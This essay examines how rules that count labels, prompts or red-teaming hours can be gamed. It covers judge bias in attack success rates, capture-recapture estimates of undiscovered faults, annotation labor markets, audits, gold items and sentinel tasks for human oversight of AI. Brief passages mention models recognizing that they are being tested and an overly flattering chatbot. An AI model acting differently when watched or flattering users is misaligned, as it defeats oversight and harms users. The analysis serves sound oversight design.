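Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of answers from each. For the first model, the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate is 60%. For the second, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model appears safer only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes. They also cite a case in which two automated judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behavior,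 a mistake that was rare with other models. They recommend that testers report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and type of attack.

In an earlier study of red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues described "dissentive risks", such as hate speech and stereotyping, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Yu and colleagues complained that researchers had not clearly discussed how to decide when an answer counts as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues turned these concerns into conditions that a tester can check. They do not argue against all red-teaming. One harmful answer proves that a fault exists, whatever the success rate, and a developer can fix the fault without knowing how it compares with anyone else's.

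### Estimating how many faults remain

A regulator could try to estimate the missing denominator with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and release them. The share of marked fish in a second catch indicates what share of the whole population they marked the first time.

Suppose two red teams test the same model without sharing notes. The first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The first team therefore found 12 of the second team's 30 faults, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, its 40 faults imply a total of 100. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults found and *m* in common, the estimate is

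$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults between them, so about 42 remain. With only 12 faults in common, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise, and a standard calculation gives a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total. The estimate is still more useful to a regulator than the number of prompts, because a team that sends the same prompt a hundred times finds no additional faults and does not change the estimate.

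The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the first team found it. Red teams can easily violate this assumption. If both work through the same published list of attacks, they will find many of the same faults. With 24 in common instead of 12, the estimate falls to 50 and the teams have found 46, for apparent coverage of 92%. If there are really 100 faults, they have found fewer than half. Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. If one tests medical answers and the other tests privacy, they may share only three faults, and the estimate rises to 400.

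The method can also fail when the teams are independent, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 80 easy faults and 200 hard ones. The first team finds 36 easy faults and four hard ones, and the second finds 27 and three. By chance, they will have about 12 easy faults in common and almost certainly no hard ones. The teams' totals are again 40 and 30, with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 100, although the model has 280 faults and the teams have found about a fifth of them. The hard faults barely affect the estimate because the teams rarely find them. They may also be the most serious, but the calculation counts every fault equally, whether it is a rude joke or instructions for a weapon.

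Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same fault. If the first team reports a wrong dose of ibuprofen and the second a wrong dose of aspirin, counting them as one fault increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total number of faults. A developer that wanted to show high coverage would have reason to define faults broadly and hire two similar teams.

The model also has to stay the same during both tests. If the developer fixes the first team's 40 faults before the second team starts, the two teams will find no faults in common and the formula will divide by zero, even though a regulator would want those faults fixed.

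## The pressure to buy cheap annotation

A developer that has to reach a required number of labels will often buy them from a data company, which may get its workers from another firm. Companies along this chain can save money by speeding up the work, and the developer has the least direct view of how workers do it. None of the cases that follow involved a legal minimum number of labels, so they show how the annotation market behaves without one.

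### From developer to annotator

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers, documents one contracting chain that begins with Google. The Alphabet Workers Union, a local of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), released the study in 2025 with TechEquity, an advocacy group. Google buys ratings of its AI's answers from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, such as Digitive and Cynet.

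Other chains are shorter. Scale AI recruits freelancers directly through its platform Outlier, and Mercor hires contractors for developers such as OpenAI. The journalist Tara Milutis calls these companies "labor middlemen" in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

Annotators know best whether they have read the answers, but they often know little else about the project. According to 凤凰网, they can usually only guess which developer they work for, and their contracts forbid them to name it even to colleagues. An annotator who thinks a project is producing bad labels would therefore find it hard to warn the developer.

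A reviewer sees the label and any written reasons for it. The data company can also see how long each task took and how the annotator did on test items. A worker at Telus, another Google supplier, told the union's researchers that the company rates its workers on test items every week.

Some data companies may record much more. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarizing a Reuters report, describes allegations that up to 19 trackers follow Outlier's workers and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a collective in Paris, found that they could turn the recorded data into a video of a whole work session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected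 the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and workers agree to them.

Monitoring can make the records less accurate. 凤凰网 reports that Chris, a television writer, worked for Mercor under software that timed him to the second. He noticed that colleagues who went over the target time tended to disappear from the project. So he turned the timer off while he read instructions and whenever he ran over, and worked those minutes unpaid. If many people do this, the records understate how long tasks take, and managers may set the next targets too low. A rule that counted hours would depend on records like these.

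When the labels arrive, the developer can have its own staff relabel a sample or test whether the new batch improves the reward model. Both checks take time, and if the reward model doesn't improve as hoped, that result doesn't show which annotators were careless.

### Pay, numbers and contracts

The union's survey found a median wage of $15 an hour. Part-time employees earned $14.60, independent contractors $20.50 and full-time employees $21. At the median of 29 paid hours a week, $15 an hour comes to $22,620 a year.

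Experts can earn far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives that rate for civil rights attorneys, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports higher rates at the top of the market. Developers will evidently pay for judgment when they think it will improve their product.

Prices for the same kind of work can also vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the hourly rates that platforms advertised for jobs open to US residents on December 4, 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical category, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of this gap probably reflects different qualifications, but it suggests that a buyer who cares only about price can find much cheaper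 annotation.

Advertised rates can overstate earnings because workers may spend unpaid time waiting for tasks. In the union's survey, 66% of respondents waited at least three hours a week, and only 30% said their employer paid them when there was no work. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report that accuses Outlier of luring people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work.

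The size of the workforce is uncertain. More than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, according to Bot Mutiny, though many of them may do very little. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At $90 an hour, that would pay for about an hour and a half of work, so the average contractor either works short days or earns much less than that rate.

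Contracts can end abruptly. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in Longreads (2026) that four platforms hired and fired her on a total of seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". The company once dismissed thousands of data labelers and then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay, according to Futurism.

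Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed in the 凤凰网 article said that requirements grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as a project went on. This could happen without anyone intending to lower quality. If a data company agrees on a price per label and the developer then asks for more detailed judgments without paying more, the company has to accept a smaller profit or get more work out of each paid hour.

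Short projects also give annotators little time to learn. Raja attributed some of the later benefits of California's hospital staffing law to nurses gaining experience, and an annotator who changes projects every two weeks may never gain comparable experience.

### The buyer's choice

Suppose a rule requires 100,000 labels and a developer can choose between two vendors. One sells careful labels with a 10% error rate for $3 each, and the other sells hurried labels with a 30% error rate for $1. (These prices and error rates are invented.) The formula for the effective number of labels, *n*(1 − 2*e*)², gives the following comparison:

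| | Careful labels | Hurried labels |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Effective number of labels | 64,000 | 16,000 |
| Price per effective label | $4.69 | $6.25 |
| Do they satisfy the rule? | Yes | Yes |

Careful labels give more information per dollar, and would at any price below $4. But hurried labels satisfy the rule for a third of the money. The extra $200,000 for careful labels buys the developer another 48,000 effective labels at about $4.17 each, and it will pay this only if they are worth more than that to its business.

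The rule can even lead a developer to abandon careful labels that it would otherwise have bought. Suppose it wants as much information as 16,000 correct labels would carry. Without the rule, the cheapest way to get this is to buy 25,000 careful labels for $75,000. If the rule requires 100,000 labels, the cheapest way is to buy 100,000 hurried ones for $100,000. The developer then spends $25,000 more for the same amount of information, and the error rate of its labels rises from 10% to 30%. It does this to get the information it wants at the lowest price the rule allows, not to evade the rule.

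A developer that wants more information will still buy some careful labels. Suppose it wants the equivalent of 40,000 correct labels. Without the rule, it would buy 62,500 careful labels for $187,500. With the rule, it would buy 50,000 careful labels and 50,000 cheap ones for $200,000, as long as it could keep the two batches separate and give the careful batch more weight in training.

The diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues found make hurried labels more tempting, because losing three quarters of the effective labels only slightly reduces the gain from training. A developer still has a reason to avoid hurried annotators if it suspects they share a bias.

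The price of a label also doesn't determine how long someone spends on it. At $90 an hour, $1 pays for 40 seconds of an annotator's time and $3 pays for 2 minutes, before the vendor takes its share. At $15 an hour, the same amounts pay for 4 minutes and 12 minutes. A developer can therefore get cheap labels from experts who work quickly or from less knowledgeable people who take longer.

### Contractors who had AI do the work

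The cheapest way to produce a label that is supposed to come from a human is to have a machine make it. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published two articles on the people who rate answers for OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted, and then rate and critique several possible answers. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI to do this kind of work.

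The evidence for the dismissals comes from internal documents and interviews with three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said people had been let go for using AI, and one claimed that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. According to one document, a project can have more than ten thousand contractors. These accounts make it likely that the problem is real, but we can't estimate from them what share of the labels it affects.

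Other contractors review the work for signs of AI, typically repetitive words, punctuation common in chatbot text, and very fast work. Their instructions describe AI-detection tools as unreliable and forbid using them. The reviewers also may not use AI, even to correct grammar or translate. They are told to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to tell the person what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

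Most of these signs appear only in written comments. If an annotator asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, the label contains no suspicious wording. An annotator who waits a few minutes before clicking also avoids looking too fast. Reviewers may therefore catch mostly the people who do the least to hide their chatbot use. The secrecy also hurts annotators whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, because they will find it hard to answer the accusation.

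Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. A spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI answers, according to Futurism. The dismissals are evidence of both a problem and a real effort to control it. Mercor sells human expertise, so it has a commercial reason to make that effort even when no law requires it.

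Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies and cheated without using AI. This person sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose and at other times gave the answers "zero attention" and chose at random. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

For one annotator among many, that is probably right. Suppose one annotator in a hundred always picks the worse answer and everyone else has a 10% error rate. The overall error rate rises to 10.9%, and 100,000 labels are worth about 61,200 correct ones instead of 64,000. But if one annotator in ten chooses at random, the error rate rises to 14% and the labels are worth only about 51,800 correct ones. An inspector would count 100,000 labels in each case. There is only one anonymous source, so nobody can say which case is closer to reality.

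### Time limits, unpaid training and unclear metrics

The union study gives a broader view of why annotators might hurry. Its researchers surveyed 160 people between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to take part. The union also has an interest in the results, since it organizes GlobalLogic's raters and the study calls for stronger bargaining rights. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who compare chatbot answers. The study's percentages therefore may not hold for the workforce as a whole.

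For 69% of respondents, the employer set an average estimated time for each task. More than half of this group said this time was often too short to do the task accurately. A former Outlier worker described having about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,000-word essay would take four of those minutes. A Telus worker had five paid minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, even if the video lasted three hours.

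The pressure sometimes came from competition for the developer's business. A Digitive worker recalled that a manager of Google rating projects told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

A third of respondents said they frequently skip tasks or pass them on because they have too little time. Skipping may be best for feedback quality, since it prevents a careless label. But a skipped task adds nothing to the count, so a company that must deliver 100,000 labels would have a reason to discourage skipping.

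Overall, 26% of respondents said they received no pay for training time, as did 56% of independent contractors. More than half (53%) were not paid for taking the tests that qualified them for a job. China's general standard requires training and tests but doesn't specify who bears the cost. If annotators bear it, they have a reason to finish quickly, whatever the training records show.

The study's summary also states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they aren't adequately trained for. The detailed answers add up to 83%, including 37% who said it happened only "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Another 46% said it happened several times a week or more, which is still a high share.

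Only 14% of workers said that the metrics they had to meet were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to be 97% accurate, although the written guidance did not cover the range of answers they saw. An annotator in that position may start guessing what the reviewer would choose. That would raise the accuracy score and inter-annotator agreement but make the judgments less independent.

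A former Outlier worker with business expertise described a similar problem, in which a reviewer without it marked the work down and the worker had to appeal. Managers often responded to such appeals by calling the ratings "a numbers game" and telling people to raise their average by doing more good work. If this account is accurate, a private company's own measure had already begun to distort the feedback it was supposed to protect.

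The survey recorded what people thought of their working conditions but did not measure labeling errors, so it can't show, for example, that a five-minute limit doubles the error rate. The complaints do not come only from the union's own networks, though. The Mercor workers in the 凤凰网 article described similar pressure on a platform known for expert work.

### Instructions that favor volume

Instructions to raters can also lead to poor feedback. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic and a member of the union, said in an interview with the media organization More Perfect Union that managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, when they didn't know something. Independent research might take an hour, while asking Gemini took five minutes. Lauzon said the aim was to collect as many data points as possible.

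OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for using AI, whereas Lauzon describes using it as instructed. Both uses have a similar effect on the rater's independence. If Gemini is wrong about a drug and the rater uses Gemini to check the answer, the rating will contain the same mistake and may help train it into the next version.

Google also changed a rule about expertise in late 2024, according to a TechCrunch report that the union study cites. Raters could previously skip a specialized answer if they lacked "critical expertise", but Google then encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. The change is defensible because a person who knows no medicine can still judge whether an answer is clear or follows the user's instructions. But if the developer records the result as a general preference for one answer, a judgment about style may count as a judgment about medicine. The union study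 contains no reply from GlobalLogic or Google on either point.

Better pay alone would not prevent all bad labels. An AI fact checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. This is one worker's impression, but if it is even roughly right, a developer could pay $3 for every label and still get bad ones because nobody had explained the task properly.

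### How a legal minimum could change the market

None of these companies had to meet a legal minimum, so the cases can't show that one would make labels worse. They do support one premise of the argument that it might, which is that a developer could reach a required count without good feedback because hurried, random and machine-made labels are already on the market. They also suggest that data companies have trouble detecting such labels even when they want to.

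A minimum could weaken that wish, since a developer that bought labels only to show an inspector would have less reason to check them or complain. But a developer might check more carefully if it feared a penalty for reporting fake labels as human ones.

The effect of a minimum would depend largely on how many suitable people are available. General annotators seem to have spare time, since most of the union's respondents spent hours each week waiting for tasks. A moderate minimum might give them more paid work. Physicians and lawyers are scarcer, so a minimum for specialist labels would be riskier.

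### Safety feedback that brings in no sales

The pressure to buy cheap annotation should be strongest where good feedback adds least to a developer's revenue. In the buyer's example, each additional effective label cost about $4.17. Suppose an effective label about coding brings in $6 by improving the product, while an effective label about preventing harm to strangers brings in $1. The developer would buy careful labels for coding and hurried ones for safety, even if each effective safety label were worth $20 to the public.

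Some testimony fits this prediction. The former Outlier worker described "adversarial probing" tasks that paid nothing unless the tester made the AI fail within two hours. This gave testers reason to repeat tricks they knew would work and avoid areas where faults were hard to find, both of which reduce coverage. But the worker did not specify whether the failures concerned safety or ordinary mistakes. Ordinary Outlier tasks could also expire without pay, so this isn't evidence that the company treated safety work worse.

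Judging by advertised pay, safety work is not generally the cheapest part of the annotation market. On the AITraining.jobs rate card, red-teaming and safety jobs open to US residents had a median of $90 an hour, the same as jobs in mathematics and science. Developers have also published large red-teaming efforts even though no rule set a minimum number of hours or prompts.

The cost of a label depends on how long it takes as well as the hourly rate. A red-teamer paid $90 an hour may be a security specialist with days to investigate a single weakness, while a reviewer of safety labels may have seconds for each item. Some vendors are also cheaper than others. Mercor's median rate for red-teaming and safety jobs was $50 an hour, a third of AfterQuery's $150.

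OpenAI's Project Lily shows why safety feedback and product feedback are hard to separate. The contractors rate whether an answer is helpful and well written, but they also train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Cox notes that plaintiffs in several lawsuits partly blame an earlier, overly flattering model for users' suicides. Lawsuits and bad publicity give OpenAI a financial reason to pay for this feedback, even if some customers enjoy the flattery.

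That reason is weaker for harms that nobody can trace to the developer. If a chatbot helps someone defraud a pensioner, the pensioner may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A developer could test whether it buys worse feedback for such harms by having experts recheck equal samples of its safety and product labels. No developer appears to have published such a comparison.

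## Making the requirements harder to game

A regulator could have experts re-judge a random sample of safety labels, a check that no developer appears to have published. Most proposals for making a count harder to game add this kind of check or a cheaper substitute, but each also gives developers or annotators something new to get around.

### Rechecking a random sample

Suppose 5% of the labels in a batch are faulty, meaning that careful experts would reverse them. A random sample of 60 labels has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including no faulty ones. That chance is nearly the same whether the batch has 10,000 labels or a million.

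Finding a fault does not show that anyone was careless, though. If careful reviewers leave 2% of items faulty, a sample of 60 will contain at least one fault 70% of the time. A rule that allowed no faults would therefore punish most careful developers. A larger sample with a limit above zero separates good batches from bad ones much better:

| Share of the batch that is faulty | Chance of no faults in a sample of 60 | Chance of at most 20 faults in a sample of 400 |
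|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 30% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 56% |
| 8% | 0.7% | About 1% |

An audit changes behavior only if failing it costs enough. If cheating saves *s*, and the regulator catches it with probability *p* and then imposes a cost of *F*, honesty pays when

$$pF > s$$

Reading a safety item takes 56 seconds, the average in the *PERSONAJUDGE* study, and approving it unread takes perhaps two. For a batch of 100,000 items, approving without reading saves the developer 1,500 hours, or $45,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. If the regulator audits every batch and nearly always catches unread approvals, a penalty slightly above $45,000 is enough to deter them. If it audits one batch in five, the penalty has to exceed $225,000, which a small developer may be unable to pay.

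Preference labels are harder to audit than safety approvals because a careful annotator and a careful expert can disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share *η* of comparisons carefully and clicks at random on the rest. The annotator agrees with an expert with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}$$

where *c* measures how clear the comparisons are. If careful people split 95 to 5 on every pair, *c* is 0.81. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a random clicker 50%, so about a dozen rechecked labels can tell them apart. If careful people split 60 to 40, *c* is only 0.04. The careful annotator agrees 52% of the time, and it takes nearly 7,000 rechecked labels to distinguish that from clicking.

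On three real datasets with many close comparisons, researchers found that even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 rechecked labels per annotator. If an annotator makes 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay experts to do the labeling, and someone would still have to check the experts. A regulator has an easier job because it needs to judge the developer's batch, not each annotator.

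A developer can spoil an audit by choosing the sample, learning in advance which items are in it, or choosing friendly experts. The regulator should therefore draw the sample after the developer has closed the batch, and pick the experts itself. The experts should not see the original labels.

### Gold items

Gold items take less work, because someone has to work out each answer only once. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a good gold item has an answer that is certain and looks like the rest of the work. To find candidates, they took the comparisons on which a reward model was most confident. On most of their six datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the tenth of items on which it was most confident.

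They then paid 90 people to pick the safer of two answers in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks looked like ordinary comparisons. For the other 45, they contained an instruction such as "select Response 1". Accuracy on the other seven comparisons was as follows:

| Type of check | People who passed both | People who failed at least one |
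|---|---|---|
| Hidden gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Obvious instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Hidden items separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better. The experiment was small, and all nine comparisons had fairly clear answers, so it doesn't show how well gold items predict accuracy on hard comparisons.

The paper proves that uncertainty about who earns the bonus shrinks only slowly as more gold items are added to the test, because annotators adjust their effort. If their effort were fixed, a longer test would very quickly make it almost certain who passed. But annotators who know the test is precise can safely work less, as long as they stay just above the pass mark. The paper recommends a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred.

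Annotators can also work out which items are gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool of gold items is small, items recur and workers flag them. If each ordinary item goes to one annotator and gold items go to everyone, two annotators can identify the gold items by comparing what they were given, since only those items will appear in both sets.

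In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that let workers pool this information. It detected gold items on data from a commercial platform. Workers who used it spent more time on the flagged items, as expected, but they did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. This is reassuring, although workers under severe time pressure might respond differently.

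### Repeat questions and agreement

A company can avoid needing correct answers by showing annotators some comparisons twice. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a person who judges a share *η* of items carefully gives the same label both times with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where *δ* allows for careful people who change their minds. If *δ* is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats the label 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of items does so 86% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. These figures don't depend on how evenly the population is divided, so on close comparisons repeats can reveal more per item than an expert's opinion.

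The model assumes that careless people click at random, but an annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading anything, by always picking the longer answer or by pasting each pair into the same reliable chatbot. Swapping the order of the answers catches people who always click on the left, but it doesn't catch either of these strategies. Ghafouri and colleagues add that consistency checks miss people who consistently misread the criterion.

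Agreement between annotators has a similar weakness. Suppose careful people split 80 to 20 on each comparison. Two people who read the answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while two who always choose the longer answer will agree every time, even if they never talk to each other. A company that paid for agreement would therefore give its annotators a reason to choose by length without reading the answers.

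Economists have designed subtler payments, known as peer prediction, that depend on other people's answers and are meant to make honesty the best strategy. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) compared schemes that combine peer prediction with random spot checks to schemes that use spot checks alone. To make honesty more attractive than other ways of coordinating, the combined schemes needed, under natural conditions, at least as many checks against the truth as spot checks alone.

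Low agreement is still a useful warning that instructions are unclear. High agreement is weaker evidence of quality, because annotators under the same strain may agree because of a shared bias.

### Several measures, some unannounced

Using several measures at once makes gaming harder if cheating on one shows up in another. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will be consistent on repeated items but will fail gold items in which the longer answer is wrong. An audit would catch slow random clicking that looks normal in a log of hours. For red-teaming, a regulator could compare the number of prompts with the overlap between two teams' findings.

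Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2026, recommend keeping such measures separate. They warn that a combined score hides trade-offs, since a system can improve on one dimension while getting worse on another. But separate pass marks also increase the number of honest developers who fail. A developer with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all five only 77% of the time. To reduce these failures, the regulator can set looser limits or allow retests, but both also help dishonest developers.

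A regulator can make any of these measures harder to prepare for by varying when it audits, which items it draws, or which of several measures it applies. Varying the timing alone is not enough, because an annotation firm could guess the date of a visit, as some nursing homes did. But the firm can't improve labels it has already handed over, so the regulator can draw its sample from those.

### Testing the model and asking for a plan

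Tests of the trained model come closest to the outcome a regulator wants, but they are poor at finding careless annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that the results arrive late and are noisy, and that developers mix each person's labels with other people's and with data from AI models. A bad result therefore can't be traced to one annotator or vendor. Developers can also train on the test questions, and Gasser and his coauthors note that leading models can sometimes recognize that they are taking a test. Such tests work better as a final check on the developer than for managing the people who supply the labels.

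A regulator can also require a plan instead of fixed numbers. One example is the Predetermined Change Control Plan that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical devices containing AI. A company states in advance how it will modify the device, validate each change, and assess the results. Similarly, a regulator could require an AI developer to state, before buying labels, what the labels should teach the model, how the developer will check them, and what result would count as failure.

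A developer that has to write its plan in advance can't redefine success after seeing the data. But it can fill the plan with standard phrases and choose a definition of failure that it will never meet. The EU's code moved toward this approach when its drafters replaced the hours targets with explanations from developers, and nobody yet knows whether those explanations are any harder to fake.

### Paying people to check a machine that is nearly always right

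As an AI model's suggestions improve, reviewers have less to gain from checking them carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they show that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. A company may then rationally delay using a better model, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable model that keeps people alert. Wharton warns that requiring a human in the loop without changing incentives can create an illusion of control.

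A simple version shows why. Suppose the AI's suggestion is wrong with probability *m*. A reviewer chooses an effort *x* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error if there is one. The effort costs the reviewer *x*²/2 dollars' worth of time and attention, or 50 cents for full effort. The final answer is correct with probability

$$1-m(1-x)$$

If the company pays *R* dollars for each correct answer, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rm* and raises the reviewer's cost at the rate *x*. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, at *x* = *Rm*. To get an effort of 0.8, which costs the reviewer 32 cents, the company has to offer *R* = 0.8/*m*:

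| How often the AI is wrong | Required pay per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8 |
| 1% | $80 |
| 0.1% | $800 |

Most of this money rewards reviewers for answers that would have been correct anyway.

People respond to rewards for effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that without them, people default to accepting the AI's recommendation, even when their own judgment would be better. Bonuses that adapted to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. However, they also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks, and they could lead people to rely too little on an AI that outperformed them. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how workers may misjudge the AI's capability and therefore put in the wrong amount of effort.

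### Planting wrong suggestions

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) extend Bastani and Cachon's result and propose a way around it. They assume that every task has a correct answer, that reviewers respond rationally to pay, and that the company can't observe effort. They also assume that reviewers either correct the AI's mistakes or let them through, and never introduce new ones. In their model, effort has diminishing returns and an increasing cost, and pay can't be negative.

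They first prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy and reviewers don't mind risk, keeping effort above any fixed level costs at least a constant times 1/*m*. They then allow any payment rule based on accuracy, including ordinary gold items, random spot checks and agreement with other people. The minimum cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but for reviewers who don't mind risk it grows only in proportion to log(1/*m*). Reducing the AI's error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies 1/*m* by a hundred but only triples log(1/*m*), so a clever payment rule might be much cheaper than the figures in the table.

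The general proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every level of AI accuracy. A company that knows how often its AI is wrong could tailor the rule to that error rate, but it would have to check many more items. At an error rate of 0.1%, only one checked item in a thousand contains an error for the reviewer to catch.

Their solution is to give reviewers more to catch:

1. The company randomly turns a share *ρ* of tasks into sentinel tasks, in which the AI's suggestion is deliberately wrong and the company knows the right answer.
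2. It tells reviewers how common these tasks are and what bonus *b* they will earn for correcting one, but not which tasks they are.
3. Reviewers choose how carefully to check before they know whether a task is a sentinel.
4. The company pays the bonus for each sentinel that a reviewer corrects.

In the general model, reviewers choose the effort at which

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(x)=c'(x)$$

Here *μ*(*b*) is the value of the bonus to the reviewer, *q*′(*x*) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of catching an error, and *c*′(*x*) is the cost of that extra effort. In the simple version, the condition becomes *x* = *ρb*. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a $16 bonus produces an effort of 0.8, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × $16 × 0.8, or 64 cents per task. Both figures are the same whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%, because its natural error rate doesn't appear in the condition.

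Ordinary gold items don't have this effect because the AI's suggestion on them is usually right, so a reviewer who accepts every suggestion will usually pass them but fail the sentinels.

Reviewers must not be able to recognize sentinels. The company can create sentinels by altering correct suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural errors. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, which look natural but are in limited supply. If reviewers can always recognize sentinels, they have no reason to check anything else. If they can partly tell, their effort depends on how likely they think it is that a task is a sentinel. In the simple version, reviewers who put that chance at 4% instead of 5% reduce their effort from 0.8 to 0.64.

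Yin and colleagues tested the mechanism together with a method for choosing which items people should check. The combination cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% when estimating approval of US presidential candidates' messages and by about 70% for a question about proteins. The data were real, but the reviewers were simulated and, at least in the main experiments, followed the model's assumptions. In a further test, simulated reviewers made only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, and the method still beat the alternatives. It is unknown whether real reviewers would respond this way, and the savings apply to statistical estimates, not to training a reward model.

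The assumption that pay can't be negative need not hold for regulation. A company can't reasonably charge a reviewer $80 for a missed error, but a regulator can fine a developer. In the simple version with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, an $80 penalty per missed error creates the same incentive as paying $80 per correct answer, but the expected penalty is only 16 cents per item because missed errors are rare. Fines therefore avoid much of the cost of the paradox, as long as someone finds the errors.

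### Objections to stricter checks

Every new metric also becomes a target, but some targets are harder to hit without doing the work. The cheapest way to raise a label count is to pay people to click through items without careful review. To lower the error rate in a fresh, blind audit, a developer has to reduce the number of faults, put easier items in the batch, or get reviewers to imitate the auditors' tastes. The regulator wants the first and can watch for the other two.

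Secret tests are also in tension with fair notice, the principle that people should know what the law demands before they face a penalty. The regulator can give fair notice by publishing the standard, method, sample size and penalty, and hiding only which items it will draw. Sentinel tasks work the same way, since reviewers know the odds and the bonus. After an audit, the regulator should disclose the disputed items so that the developer can appeal, even though the regulator can't reuse them.

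Measures based on agreement can penalize honest dissent. If 30% of careful people prefer answer B, an annotator in that minority earns more by guessing what the majority will say. Auditors can avoid this by counting a label as faulty only when several experts independently reject it, and by leaving genuinely divided items out of the error rate. However, annotators can then click at random on those items without being penalized.

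Hard tasks often lack the known answers that gold items need. Even the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam were often in dispute. Planted errors help because a company that multiplies a correct dose by ten knows the new answer is worse, even if it can't say what a perfect answer would be. But planted errors test reviewers only on mistakes that someone thought to plant.

Audits need skilled people, and regulators have few, but the work is limited. If two experts each spend six minutes on each of 400 items, an audit takes 80 hours, or $8,000 at $100 an hour. Auditing 200 developers four times a year would cost $6.4 million, plus the cost of staff to run the program. The regulator could charge developers for the audits as long as it chose the auditors itself.

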